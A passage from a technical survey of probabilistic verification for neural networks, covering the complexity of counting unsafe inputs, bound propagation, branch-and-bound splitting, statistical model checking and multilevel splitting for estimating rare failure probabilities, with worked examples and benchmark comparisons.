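The NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues for ReLU networks is about whether some input in a given region leads to a bad output. The natural evidence is the bad input itself, which can be checked by running the network on it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, noticed a gap in Katz and colleagues' version of this argument, which did not rule out that every bad input needs an enormous number of digits. They instead use the list of which ReLUs are active as evidence. Once this list is fixed, the problem is linear,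 and linear programming finds a bad input of manageable length in polynomial time.

One proves that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, by translating logical formulas into networks. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes "a or b or c" as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) and adds up the results to test whether every clause holds. The proof must also handle inputs between 0 and 1, because setting a, b and c to 1/3 would make the "or" true although none of them is true. Sälzer and Lange repaired this part of the proof too, and showed that the problem stays NP-hard with a single hidden layer and one output.

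Probabilistic robustness depends on how many inputs are unsafe. The class #P ("sharp P") contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, and a problem in #P is *#P-complete* if every problem in the class reduces to it. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, proved that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete. In the translation from logic, each way of making the formula true corresponds to exactly one unsafe input, so the counts agree. Counting unsafe inputs is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, because the count also settles that question.

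Counting unsafe inputs requires a finite grid of inputs. In one example, a network has two inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Of the 10,201 grid points, 8,951 are unsafe, so a uniformly random point is unsafe with probability 87.7%.

A user who sets a threshold only needs to know whether the probability is above or below it. *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this question is complete for PP, the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can answer correctly with probability above 1/2. That probability can be so close to 1/2 that making a wrong answer unlikely takes exponentially many repetitions. Sampling is therefore quick when the true probability of robustness is far from the threshold, but may be impractically slow when it is close.

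Probabilistic robustness can be harder to check exactly than adversarial robustness, although Mangal and colleagues expected it to be easier. For a linear classifier with arbitrary weights, finding the worst perturbation takes a single sum. If noise changes each input by −ε or +ε at random, computing the exact probability of an error requires counting the sign patterns whose weighted sum passes the cut-off. This is the counting version of the knapsack problem, which is #P-complete.

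According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), adding random noise to the weights does not make the yes-or-no question easy, and letting an adversary choose the weights from a given range puts it beyond the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly hard complexity classes that begins with P and NP.

These results all describe the worst case over networks of a given size. Boetius and colleagues note that the #P-hardness of their problem does not determine which instances are solvable in practice.

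## Guaranteed bounds on a network's failure probability

Computing the exact probability that a network withstands random noise is #P-hard, but lower and upper bounds on it are often enough for a verdict, as with abstract models. All the methods in this section depend on enclosing the network's outputs over a whole region of inputs.

### Bound propagation

*Bound propagation* passes lower and upper bounds through a network layer by layer. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, work through an example with two inputs, where x₁ ranges from −2 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 3:

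- z₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(−3x₁ + 4x₂)
- z₃ = ReLU(4z₁ − 2z₂) and z₄ = ReLU(2z₁ + z₂)
- y = −2z₃ + z₄

The simplest version, interval arithmetic, gives every value its own range. The sum 2x₁ + x₂ lies between −5 and 7, so z₁ lies between 0 and 7. In the same way, z₂ lies between 0 and 18, z₃ between 0 and 28, and z₄ between 0 and 32. The output y therefore lies between −56 and 32.

This range is correct but too wide. An output of −56 would need z₃ = 28 and z₄ = 0 at the same input. But z₃ can only be 28 if z₁ is 7, and then z₄ is at least 14. Interval arithmetic still includes −56 because it does not record that z₃ and z₄ depend on the same inputs.

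*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of such dependencies by bounding the output with linear functions of the inputs. The only obstacle is the ReLU. If its input t can be anywhere from a negative number l to a positive number u, the ReLU is *unstable*, and we can enclose it between two straight lines:

0 ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over that range. Other lower lines are possible, such as t itself. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign is already linear, so it needs no approximation.

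To find a lower bound on y, we start at the output and work backwards. Because z₃ has a negative coefficient, we replace it by its upper line, 0.4375(4z₁ − 2z₂) + 15.75. The input of z₄ is never negative, so z₄ is exactly 2z₁ + z₂. This gives

y ≥ −1.5z₁ + 2.75z₂ − 31.5.

Now z₁ has a negative coefficient and z₂ a positive one, so we use the upper line for z₁ and 0 for z₂:

y ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875

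The right-hand side is smallest at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, where it equals −42. The corresponding upper bound is 24.3. An exact but much slower method gives the output's true range, which is −33 to 18.89. The linear method used here, CROWN, is sound but incomplete, and most of the verifiers below rely on it.

### From a linear bound to a probability

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, observed that such a linear bound also gives a probability at almost no extra cost. Suppose that y > 0 means the network's decision is correct, and that g(x) = a·x + d is a linear lower bound on y that holds for every input in a region R. If the random input X has a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean x₀ and covariance matrix Σ, then g(X) is also normal, because it is a weighted sum of normal variables. Its mean is μ = a·x₀ + d and its variance is σ² = aΣaᵀ. Writing Φ for the standard normal distribution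 function, we get

Pr(g(X) > 0) = Φ(μ/σ).

Whenever X lies in R and g(X) is positive, y is positive too. But normal noise has no limits, so X sometimes falls outside R, where g may exceed y. Subtracting the probability of those cases gives a valid bound:

Pr(y > 0) ≥ Φ(μ/σ) − Pr(X is outside R)

For example, the network y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) has a single ReLU. If x₀ = (0, 0) and R contains all inputs with both coordinates between −0.6 and 0.6, the ReLU's input ranges from −1.2 to 1.2, so its upper line gives y ≥ 0.4 − 0.5(x₁ + x₂). At the corner (0.6, 0.6), y is −0.2, so the network is not adversarially robust on R.

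If we add independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.2 to each input, the linear bound has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.141, so it is positive with probability Φ(2.83) ≈ 0.9977. Subtracting the probability that the noise leaves R, 0.0054, gives a guaranteed lower bound of 0.992. The true probability is 0.9998.

The subtracted term matters much more when there are many inputs. Weng and colleagues leave it out of their formula, which they mark as approximate. They instead require R to contain 99.7% of the noise, citing the rule that a normal variable has a 99.7% chance of falling within three standard deviations of its mean. But that rule applies to a single variable. If R allows each of 784 independent inputs three standard deviations, the probability that all of them stay inside is 0.9973⁷⁸⁴, or about 12%, and the corrected bound is useless. To contain 99.7% of the noise, R would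 have to allow about 4.6 standard deviations per input.

For independent noise that never exceeds ε and is symmetric around 0, no correction is necessary. Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on sums of independent bounded variables, to show that the linear bound fails with probability at most exp(−μ²/(2ε²‖a‖²)), where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. The bound on this probability is conservative because it uses only the range of the noise. For the linear classifier with 784 inputs in the previous section, it limits the probability of an error to 1.7%, while a bound that uses the uniform distribution gives five in a million.

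On a digit classifier with two layers of 1,024 units, averaged over ten images, the worst-case method certified perturbations of up to 0.032 per pixel. PROVEN certified 0.056 with probability 99.99%. The gain was 76% for this network but only 11% for a seven-layer network trained on small photographs, since the straight lines add some error at every layer. Asking for less certainty hardly helped. With a required probability of 5% instead of 99.99%, the figure for the digit classifier rose only from 0.056 to 0.058, so the looseness of the linear bound was the real limit. (Weng and colleagues call the 99.99% a confidence, but it is a probability over the noise, not the confidence level of a sampling procedure.)

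### Splitting the inputs

Bounds get tighter on smaller regions, because fewer ReLUs are unstable and the straight lines fit the others more closely. *Branch and bound* uses this by splitting a problem into parts, bounding each, and splitting again only the parts left undecided. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues applies it to boxes of inputs:

1. Start with one box that contains the whole input space, a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.
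2. Pick the undecided boxes with the highest probability and bound the network's output on each.
3. If every output from a box is safe, add the box's probability to the lower bound. If every output is unsafe, subtract it from the upper bound.
4. Halve each of the other boxes along one side and go back to step 2.

We return to y = 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), now with inputs uniform on the unit square, and call an input safe if y ≥ 0. We ignore boundaries, which have probability zero. Over the whole square, y ranges from −1 to 1, so the first box is undecided. Two halvings divide it into quarters. In the bottom left quarter, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, so every input is safe. In the top right quarter, it is at least 1, so every input is unsafe. The probability that an input is safe therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

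The other two quarters contain both safe and unsafe inputs. Dividing each into four smaller squares gives one safe square, one unsafe square and two undecided ones. Each small square has probability 1/16, so the lower bound rises by 2/16 and the upper bound falls by 2/16:

| Rounds of quartering | Lower bound | Upper bound | Undecided boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 |
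| 2 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | 0.5625 | 8 |

The true value is 0.5. The bounds are valid at every stage, so a user can stop as soon as the bounds show whether a requirement is met. Checking that the value is at least 0.3 takes two rounds.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, and that it is complete if the probability doesn't equal the threshold and the inputs whose output lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe have probability zero. The proof also requires that the algorithm keep halving every side. Their fastest rule for choosing a side, which tries each possible split with interval arithmetic and takes the most promising, doesn't guarantee this. Halving the longest side every few steps restores the guarantee with little extra computation.

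The algorithm uses boxes because their probabilities are easy to compute. When the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of the intervals that form its sides. Correlated normal inputs are a linear function of independent normal variables, so one can add that function to the network as an extra first layer and split the independent variables instead.

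For a fairness requirement, the algorithm bounds several probabilities at once and combines them by interval arithmetic. Suppose the two groups of applicants are equally large, so that the demographic parity ratio from the previous section reduces to p₁/p₃. If p₁ lies between 0.14 and 0.16 and p₃ between 0.19 and 0.21, their ratio lies between 0.67 and 0.84, so it could be above or below the required 0.8. Once the algorithm tightens the bounds to 0.145–0.155 for p₁ and 0.195–0.205 for p₃, the ratio is at most 0.795 and the network fails the requirement.

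### How undecided boxes multiply

The undecided boxes are the ones that the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs passes through. On the square, the boundary is a line, and each round doubles the number of boxes along it. With more input variables, the number grows much faster.

We can extend the example to n inputs with y = n/2 − ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ), which is again safe with probability 0.5. Halving every side once gives 2ⁿ boxes. The box with all the lower halves is entirely safe, the one with all the upper halves is entirely unsafe, and the rest are undecided. With ten inputs, 1,022 of the 1,024 boxes are undecided, so the bounds are 0.001 and 0.999.

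The example with two inputs needs seven rounds to bring the bounds within 0.01 of each other, and 128 boxes remain undecided. With ten inputs, it needs nine rounds, and about 10²⁵ boxes remain undecided. With the 784 inputs of a small image, even the first round would produce about 10²³⁶ boxes. Choosing well which sides to halve helps a lot if only a few inputs affect the decision, but in this network all inputs matter equally.

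Boetius and colleagues measured this growth on networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They checked demographic parity with one to eight input variables. The algorithm took less than 30 minutes for up to seven variables but more than an hour for eight, which have 2.4 billion possible combinations of values. With four variables, running times barely changed between a network with a layer of 10 units and one with a layer of 10,000. However, the larger networks were no more accurate on this task and may have learned equally simple boundaries.

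### Comparisons with earlier verifiers

Boetius and colleagues compared their branch and bound algorithm with three earlier sound methods. One of these, the 2017 fairness verifier FairSquare, also divides the input space into boxes, but it finds them with a constraint solver, which is slow. On benchmarks with networks of one or two hidden units, FairSquare took a median of 44 seconds, while branch and bound took 4 seconds on the same instances. Branch and bound also solved four instances on which FairSquare timed out after 15 minutes.

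SpaceScanner instead follows the network's computation and collects the conditions under which each ReLU is active or inactive. This divides the input space into polytopes, which are regions with flat sides at any angle. Its developers had tested it on one of the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, which Katz and colleagues verified with Reluplex. Boetius and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 reference inputs, bounding the probability of each of the network's five possible decisions under noise. Branch and bound took 21 seconds on average and at most 209, while SpaceScanner's developers had reported an average of 33 minutes on faster hardware. The new experiment drew its reference inputs at random, so the two averages may not cover the same problems. The noise also changed only two of the network's five inputs, which suits branch and bound because it splits inputs.

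The third comparison let all five inputs vary uniformly over a region and asked how often the network violates a safety property. ProVe_SLR, an exact counter for the #DNN problem, splits boxes until it knows the precise rate. Branch and bound gives a range at any time:

| ACAS Xu network | Range after 10 seconds | Range after 1 hour | Exact rate, and time to compute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43%, 8 h 46 min |
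| 4,9 | 0–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15%, 12 h 21 min |
| 5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20%, 4 h 35 min |

Ten seconds are enough for all three networks if the requirement is a violation rate of at most 5%, but an hour is not enough for the first network if the limit is 1.5%.

### Cutting near the boundary

Halving places cuts without regard to where the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs lies. Suppose a single input is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and is safe up to 0.3 and unsafe above it. Cuts at 0.29 and 0.31 leave only 2% of the probability undecided, while repeated halving needs six cuts to get below that.

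*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses random samples to choose where to cut. The algorithm takes the undecided box with the highest probability and runs the network on inputs drawn from it. If it finds both safe and unsafe inputs, it draws more, favouring those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. It then fits a *regression tree* to the samples. The tree predicts a value by comparing one input variable at a time with a cut-off, so its leaves are boxes, and a well-fitted tree makes its cuts near the boundary.

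CROWN then checks each leaf. The method is sound because it uses random samples only to choose where to cut. A bad sample slows the method down but can't produce a wrong bound.

Li and colleagues tested it on nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs. It took 47 to 386 seconds and left a gap of 0.015 to 0.076 between the lower and upper bounds. ProbStar, a verifier that tracks sets of inputs through the ReLUs exactly, left gaps of 0.046 to 0.120 and took longer on every network. Plain branch and bound did not finish within two hours on any of them. That baseline always halved the longest side, so the test did not measure the faster splitting rule of Boetius and colleagues.

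The remaining gaps come partly from the stopping rule. The version of the algorithm that was proved correct stops when the total probability of the undecided boxes is small, but the version used in the experiments stopped when no single undecided box had a probability above 0.00001. A gap of 0.067 therefore means that the boundary still crosses at least 6,700 boxes.

On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the gap ranged from 0.08 to 0.65 across four tests. ProbStar's gaps were larger, from 0.36 to 0.83, but a gap of 0.65 is still too wide for most purposes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, their method still performs poorly when there are many inputs.

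### Splitting on neurons

Verifiers for adversarial robustness avoid much of this growth by splitting on ReLUs instead of inputs. Like Reluplex, they treat the active and inactive cases of an unstable ReLU separately, which tightens the bounds on later layers.

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, extend this to probabilities. If t is the input of the chosen ReLU, then

Pr(y > 0) = Pr(y > 0 and t ≥ 0) + Pr(y > 0 and t < 0).

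The algorithm bounds each term separately. It gets a lower bound on the first term by computing the probability that a linear lower bound on y is positive and a linear lower bound on t is at least 0. For the upper bound, it uses linear upper bounds on y and t. It adds up the bounds from all branches and splits the branch with the widest gap between its bounds. Once no ReLU in a branch is unstable, the network is linear there and the two bounds are equal. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so the algorithm always ends, although the number of branches can double with each ReLU.

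In the earlier example with normal noise around (0, 0), one split is enough. With probability 0.5, x₁ + x₂ is negative and y equals 1. Otherwise y = 1 − x₁ − x₂, which is positive if x₁ + x₂ is between 0 and 1, and this happens with probability 0.4998. Adding the two probabilities gives the exact answer, 0.9998, whereas PROVEN's bound was 0.992. On the unit square, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the ReLU is stable and the algorithm finds the probability of 0.5 without splitting.

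With neuron splitting, the branches are no longer boxes. Their sides can lie at any angle, and finding the probability of such a region takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs. Boetius and colleagues had called neuron splitting promising but named this computation as the main obstacle. Wang and Tsiotras avoid it in their experiments by estimating each probability from 100,000 random samples.

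Their verdicts are therefore only probably sound. The proof that BaB-prob is sound and complete assumes exact probabilities, but each verdict in the experiments carries a confidence level. This level was above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the verdicts, by a calculation that combines the sampling errors of all branches. With a single branch and a threshold of 0.95, an estimated lower bound of 0.953 is enough for 99.99% confidence. The calculation uses estimated variances instead of true ones. It also doesn't account for the program checking repeatedly and stopping at the first sufficient result, so the real confidence may be somewhat lower.

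The main experiments added normal noise to correctly classified images and tested whether the correct class had at least a 0.95 probability of still scoring higher than one other class, chosen at random. Each verifier had 120 seconds per instance. The table gives the share of instances solved. "Input splitting" is the algorithm of Boetius and colleagues, and the BaB-prob column is for a version that splits ReLUs in layer order.

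| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 hidden layers of 256 | 784 | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| Digits, 6 hidden layers of 256 | 784 | 23% | 23% | 100% |
| Digits, 10 hidden layers of 1,024 | 784 | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| Small control networks | 2–5 | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% |

On digit images, input splitting did no better than PROVEN, which doesn't split and answers in a few hundredths of a second. With 784 inputs, halving boxes for two minutes barely helps. On ACAS Xu, input splitting instead did better than BaB-prob, which splits on ReLUs, because the networks have only five inputs but 300 ReLUs. The number of inputs isn't the only factor, though, since BaB-prob solved all the small control problems and input splitting did not solve them all.

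The choice of which ReLU to split also matters. If splitting starts with the first layer, the input of the chosen ReLU is an exact linear function, so the condition t ≥ 0 adds no error of its own. This layer order worked best on fully connected networks. Convolutional networks can have tens of thousands of ReLUs in one layer, and Wang and Tsiotras did better on them with a rule that estimates how much each split would improve the bound on the output. On the hardest convolutional network for small photographs, that rule solved 33% of instances, compared with 13% for the layer order.

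### Branch and bound as abstraction refinement

Splitting boxes resembles the refinement of abstract models described earlier, and the two methods can give exactly the same bounds. We can model the unit-square example as a Markov chain that first moves to a random point of the square, then to "safe" or "unsafe" depending on the network's output there. If we merge all the points of each quarter into one block, a policy in the resulting MDP can pick either a safe or an unsafe point in each of the two mixed quarters. So the minimum probability of reaching "safe" is 0.25 and the maximum is 0.75, as branch and bound also found.

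For a real network, bound propagation makes the result less precise than the abstract MDP. A box may contain only safe inputs but remain undecided because the bounds on its outputs are too loose. In predicate abstraction, a constraint solver usually settles such questions exactly, but this takes more computation.

Neuron splitting is closer to predicate abstraction. Each condition t ≥ 0 is a predicate on the input, but these predicates come from the network's own ReLUs, so the list is fixed from the start. Probabilistic CEGAR, by contrast, has to discover new predicates from spurious counterexamples. Branch and bound has no spurious counterexamples, and it chooses what to split by probability or by the width of the remaining gap.

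The larger difference is that a feed-forward network runs only once. In an abstract model of a system that moves from state to state, splitting one block can change the values of many others, so the model checker has to solve the equations again. In a feed-forward network, the algorithm can check each box of inputs independently. Once it has proved a box safe, that box's probability stays in the lower bound permanently, and separate processors can work on different boxes and share only their totals.

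Bisimulation would reduce the chain for the unit square from infinitely many points to two blocks, since all safe points behave alike and so do all unsafe ones. But the line between those blocks is the boundary the algorithm is meant to find, and boxes can only approximate it.

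## Estimating a probability from samples: statistical model checking and its use on networks

In the example with ten inputs, branch and bound would leave about 10²⁵ boxes undecided before its two bounds came within 0.01 of each other. Running the same network on 18,445 random samples and taking the fraction of safe outputs gives an estimate that lies within 0.01 of the true probability at least 95% of the time. The sample size needed for this accuracy does not depend on how many inputs the network has, but the estimate can still be off by more than 0.01.

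*Statistical model checking* estimates probabilities in the same way, from independent random runs, and works on any system that a computer can simulate. In the message example, a run starts in "send" and follows the transition probabilities until the message is delivered or abandoned. The program stores only the current state, so memory is not a problem even for twenty devices on a shared link, which have 10¹² states.

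### How many runs are enough

Let p be the true probability of the property and p̂ the share of k runs that satisfy it. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2kε²)

To prove it, write Xᵢ = 1 if run i satisfies the property and Xᵢ = 0 otherwise. For any t > 0, the estimate is too high by at least ε exactly when exp(t Σ(Xᵢ − p)) is at least exp(tkε). By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative variable reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Since the runs are independent, the mean of exp(t Σ(Xᵢ − p)) is a product of k factors, each at most exp(t²/8). The probability of overestimating by at least ε is therefore at most exp(kt²/8 − tkε). This bound is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2kε²). The same bound holds for underestimating, which gives the factor 2.

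For 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so k ≥ ln(40)/(2ε²). With ε = 0.01 this gives 18,445 runs, whatever the size of the model. But each further decimal place of precision takes 100 times as many runs. An error of 10⁻⁶, which interval iteration can reach on models with millions of states, would take about 1.8 × 10¹² runs.

In the message example, 18,445 runs are usually enough to confirm that the probability of delivery is at least 0.95, since the true value is 0.968. Showing that it is below 0.97 requires an error below 0.0023, which takes more than 360,000 runs.

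Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, advise against Hoeffding's bound for probabilities because it requires too many runs. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of successes. Its lower end is the value of p at which getting at least as many successes as observed would have probability 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which getting at most that many would have probability 2.5%. With this interval, 9,701 runs are enough for the same error and confidence.

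Many tools instead use textbook intervals that treat p̂ as normally distributed. These can fail badly when p is close to 0 or 1. If a failure has probability 0.01, then 50 runs contain no failure about 60% of the time. The simplest textbook interval then shrinks to the single point 0, so a nominal 95% interval contains p at most 40% of the time. Among eight tools that accept a fixed number of runs, Budde and colleagues found that five have a sound default method and three, including PRISM, do not.

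Expected values are harder to estimate, because a very rare run can contribute a very large amount. The number of transmissions in the message example has no upper limit, so a sample alone cannot rule out a true average much higher than the sample average. Budde and colleagues still get a lower bound by setting the largest samples to 0 before averaging. With 18,445 runs at 95% confidence, this means the largest 1%. In the message example, the lower bound is typically 1.05, and the true average is 1.075.

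### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

A user who only wants to compare p with a threshold θ can often stop sampling much earlier. *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Simmons, 2002) uses a test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. No practical number of runs can distinguish p from θ when they are very close, so Younes and Simmons set an *indifference region* from p₁ = θ − δ to p₀ = θ + δ, within which either verdict is acceptable. Outside this region, the user limits the probability of rejecting a true property to α and the probability of accepting a false one to β.

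After m runs, of which d satisfied the property, the test computes

R = p₁ᵈ(1 − p₁)ᵐ⁻ᵈ / (p₀ᵈ(1 − p₀)ᵐ⁻ᵈ).

This ratio compares how probable the results would be if p were p₁ with how probable they would be if p were p₀. The test then does one of three things:

- If R ≥ (1 − β)/α, it rejects the property.
- If R ≤ β/(1 − α), it accepts the property.
- Otherwise, it simulates another run.

(Younes and Simmons print the first two conditions the other way round, and so does the overview by Legay and Delahaye (2010), *Statistical Model Checking*. That must be a slip, since a long series of successes makes R small.)

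The error limits follow from the ratio. Let A = (1 − β)/α. Any series of results that ends in rejection is at least A times as probable under p₁ as under p₀. Together, these series have probability at most 1 under p₁, so they have probability at most 1/A = α/(1 − β) under p₀, which is barely more than α when β is small.

In the message example with θ = 0.95, δ = 0.01 and α = β = 0.01, each delivery multiplies R by 0.94/0.96 ≈ 0.979 and each failure multiplies it by 0.06/0.04 = 1.5. The test stops when R reaches 99 or 1/99. A device that delivered every message would pass after 219 runs. The actual device passes after about 630 runs on average, while a test with a fixed number of runs needs about 2,500. If the true probability were exactly 0.95, the sequential test would take about 2,400 runs on average, and the device could pass or fail.

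A tool cannot safely compute an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stop once the interval is narrow enough. The interval tends to be narrow when the sample contains few failures, so the procedure stops too often on misleading samples. As with value iteration, the error is not visible in the output. Of ten tools that set the number of runs automatically, Budde and colleagues found only two whose default method has been proved sound.

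Nested P operators add a second layer of sampling, because deciding whether one run satisfies the outer formula takes its own test, which can be wrong. Younes and Simmons widen the stopping conditions to allow for these errors. According to Legay and Delahaye, the number of samples then grows exponentially with the number of nested tests.

### Sampling needs a policy

Simulating a run requires a probability for every step, but an MDP does not assign probabilities to its choices. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that many tools choose among the actions uniformly at random. In the message example with the "wait" action, such a tool would return about 0.968, because the device eventually retries, while the minimum over all policies is 0.9.

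One remedy is to sample policies as well as runs. Storing a policy as a table would use up the memory that sampling saves, so *lightweight strategy sampling* represents each policy by a 32-bit number. When a run reaches a state with several actions, the program feeds this number and the state into a hash function, a fixed rule that scrambles its input, and uses the result to choose an action. A given number always produces the same action in the same state, so it defines a memoryless policy.

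D'Argenio and colleagues extend the technique to trade-offs between several goals, such as finding valuable treasure and finding it quickly. Their algorithms sample at most thousands of policies, discard the unpromising ones and estimate the rest again with fresh runs, because the best score out of thousands is probably due partly to luck. They also divide the permitted error probability among the policies so that, with the chosen confidence, all the intervals are correct at once.

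The results vary greatly between models. On a treasure-hunting model with about a million states, the sampling algorithms took 3 to 12 seconds and exact model checking took six minutes. At their worst point, the sampled trade-offs fell short of the best ones by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3. On a model with 40.6 million states, exact checking exceeded its one-hour limit. Sampling finished within half a minute, but its results fell short by a factor of 44 to 117.

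Sampling policies gives a bound in one direction only. The model allows every sampled policy, so the best value found is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the maximum. The sample may not include the best policy. The Orchard game has more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ memoryless policies, and 32 bits can distinguish only about 4.3 billion. An upper bound would require knowing the probability of drawing an optimal policy, and D'Argenio and colleagues remark that finding this probability essentially solves the original problem. Sampling can therefore refute a requirement that must hold under every policy, but it cannot confirm one.

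Sampling has the same difficulty with adversarial robustness, because an attacker is also a policy, and independent random noise almost never reproduces the attack on the linear classifier with 784 inputs. Sampling works again once something such as a noise distribution or a trained controller fixes the choices.

### Failures too rare to see

Suppose that n runs contain no failure at all. If each run fails with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

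p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n runs all succeed, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 runs, that bound is 0.0003, and at that rate a camera that takes 30 pictures a second could still produce an error about every two minutes.

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes three billion. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million to within 10% takes nearly 400 million runs. The same arithmetic limits tests for rare outputs of language models.

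### Threshold tests for classifiers

For a feed-forward classifier under random noise, a "run" is one noisy input, and testing the property means evaluating the network once. The required number of samples does not depend on the number of inputs, layers or weights. The method also doesn't need access to the weights, so it works even on networks far too large for bound propagation with splitting.

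PROVERO, a program that Baluta and colleagues presented in *Scalable Quantitative Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (2021), tests whether the failure probability is at most θ or greater than θ + η. The gap η serves as an indifference region. For small failure probabilities, the number of samples needed to distinguish θ₁ from a larger θ₂ is roughly proportional to θ₂/(θ₂ − θ₁)².

With θ = 0.01 and η = 0.01, this expression equals 200. But if the network fails on 20% of noisy inputs, a test that separates 5% from 10% is enough to show that the rate exceeds the limit, and the expression is only 40. PROVERO therefore runs tests with wider gaps first and uses the narrow one only for networks whose failure rate is close to the threshold. It divides the permitted error probability among the tests, as with the sampled policies.

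This saves little when the threshold is tiny. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) note in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* that PROVERO's number of network evaluations is inversely proportional to the threshold, because the program samples directly from the noise.

### Reaching rare failures in steps

*Multilevel splitting* estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. Kahn and Harris used it in 1951 to estimate how often particles pass through a barrier. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

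The method needs a score s(x) that measures how close an input comes to failure. For a classifier, this can be the highest output of any wrong class minus the output of the correct class, so the network fails when s(x) ≥ 0. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from the noise distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set a level L₁ that a tenth of the inputs reach, and discard the rest.
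3. Copy the surviving inputs at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, refusing any step that would take its score below L₁. For uniform noise, also refuse steps that leave the permitted region.
5. Set a higher level L₂ that a tenth of the new inputs reach, and continue until the level is 0.

Each level has a probability of 0.1, given that the input reached the previous level. If it takes six levels to reach 0, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes about 60 million network evaluations. For a probability of 10⁻¹², the number of evaluations only doubles, whereas plain sampling would need a million times as many as it does for 10⁻⁶.

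Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, using 500 properties that exact verifiers had already settled. Splitting found violations of all 172 properties that the network can violate, typically in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling with 10¹⁰ inputs took about 3 minutes per property and missed the eight rarest violations. Both methods estimated a violation probability of 0 for the other 328 properties, which the network never violates. Splitting also ran on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

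A nonzero estimate comes with inputs on which the network fails, which prove that failures exist, but the accuracy of the estimate is not guaranteed. It would be unbiased if the inputs at each level were perfect random draws from those above it, but copies that have moved a finite number of steps still resemble their originals. If the early survivors all gather in one part of the input space, the algorithm can miss a region elsewhere in which the network fails. Webb and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched those from plain sampling, but they could make this comparison only where failures are common enough for plain sampling to work, which is also where splitting is least needed.

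The method would never finish on a network that cannot fail, so it stops and returns 0 once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. A result of 0 therefore means that the failure probability is probably below this minimum.

Tit and colleagues turned splitting into a test with a stated error probability. Their version keeps N inputs and, at each step, replaces the one with the lowest score with a moved copy of another. If the draws are perfect, each removal lowers the natural logarithm of the remaining probability by a random amount that averages 1/N, and the distribution of the total after m removals is known exactly. This makes it possible to calculate in advance how many removals without a failure are enough to certify that the failure probability is below a critical level. For N = 2, a critical level of 10⁻³⁰ and an error probability of 1%, 167 removals are enough. If each replacement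 takes 40 moves, the whole test needs fewer than 7,000 network evaluations.

The stated error probability is exact only in the limit of infinitely many moves per replacement. An experiment on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks shows how much this matters. It used two moving inputs, 40 moves per replacement and a critical level of 10⁻⁵⁰. A complete verifier also reached a verdict in 219 of the 225 cases. The test agreed with it in 210 and certified nine networks that the verifier had found unsafe. Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a critical level that was still too high. But these networks have only five input variables, so if an unsafe region with probability 10⁻⁵⁰ were about equally wide in every direction, it would span 10⁻¹⁰ of each variable's range. It seems at least as likely that the moving inputs missed larger unsafe regions.

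Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) combined splitting with regression to estimate robustness over a population of meaningful inputs instead of the neighbourhood of a single image. They describe this population with a probabilistic program.

### Networks with random weights

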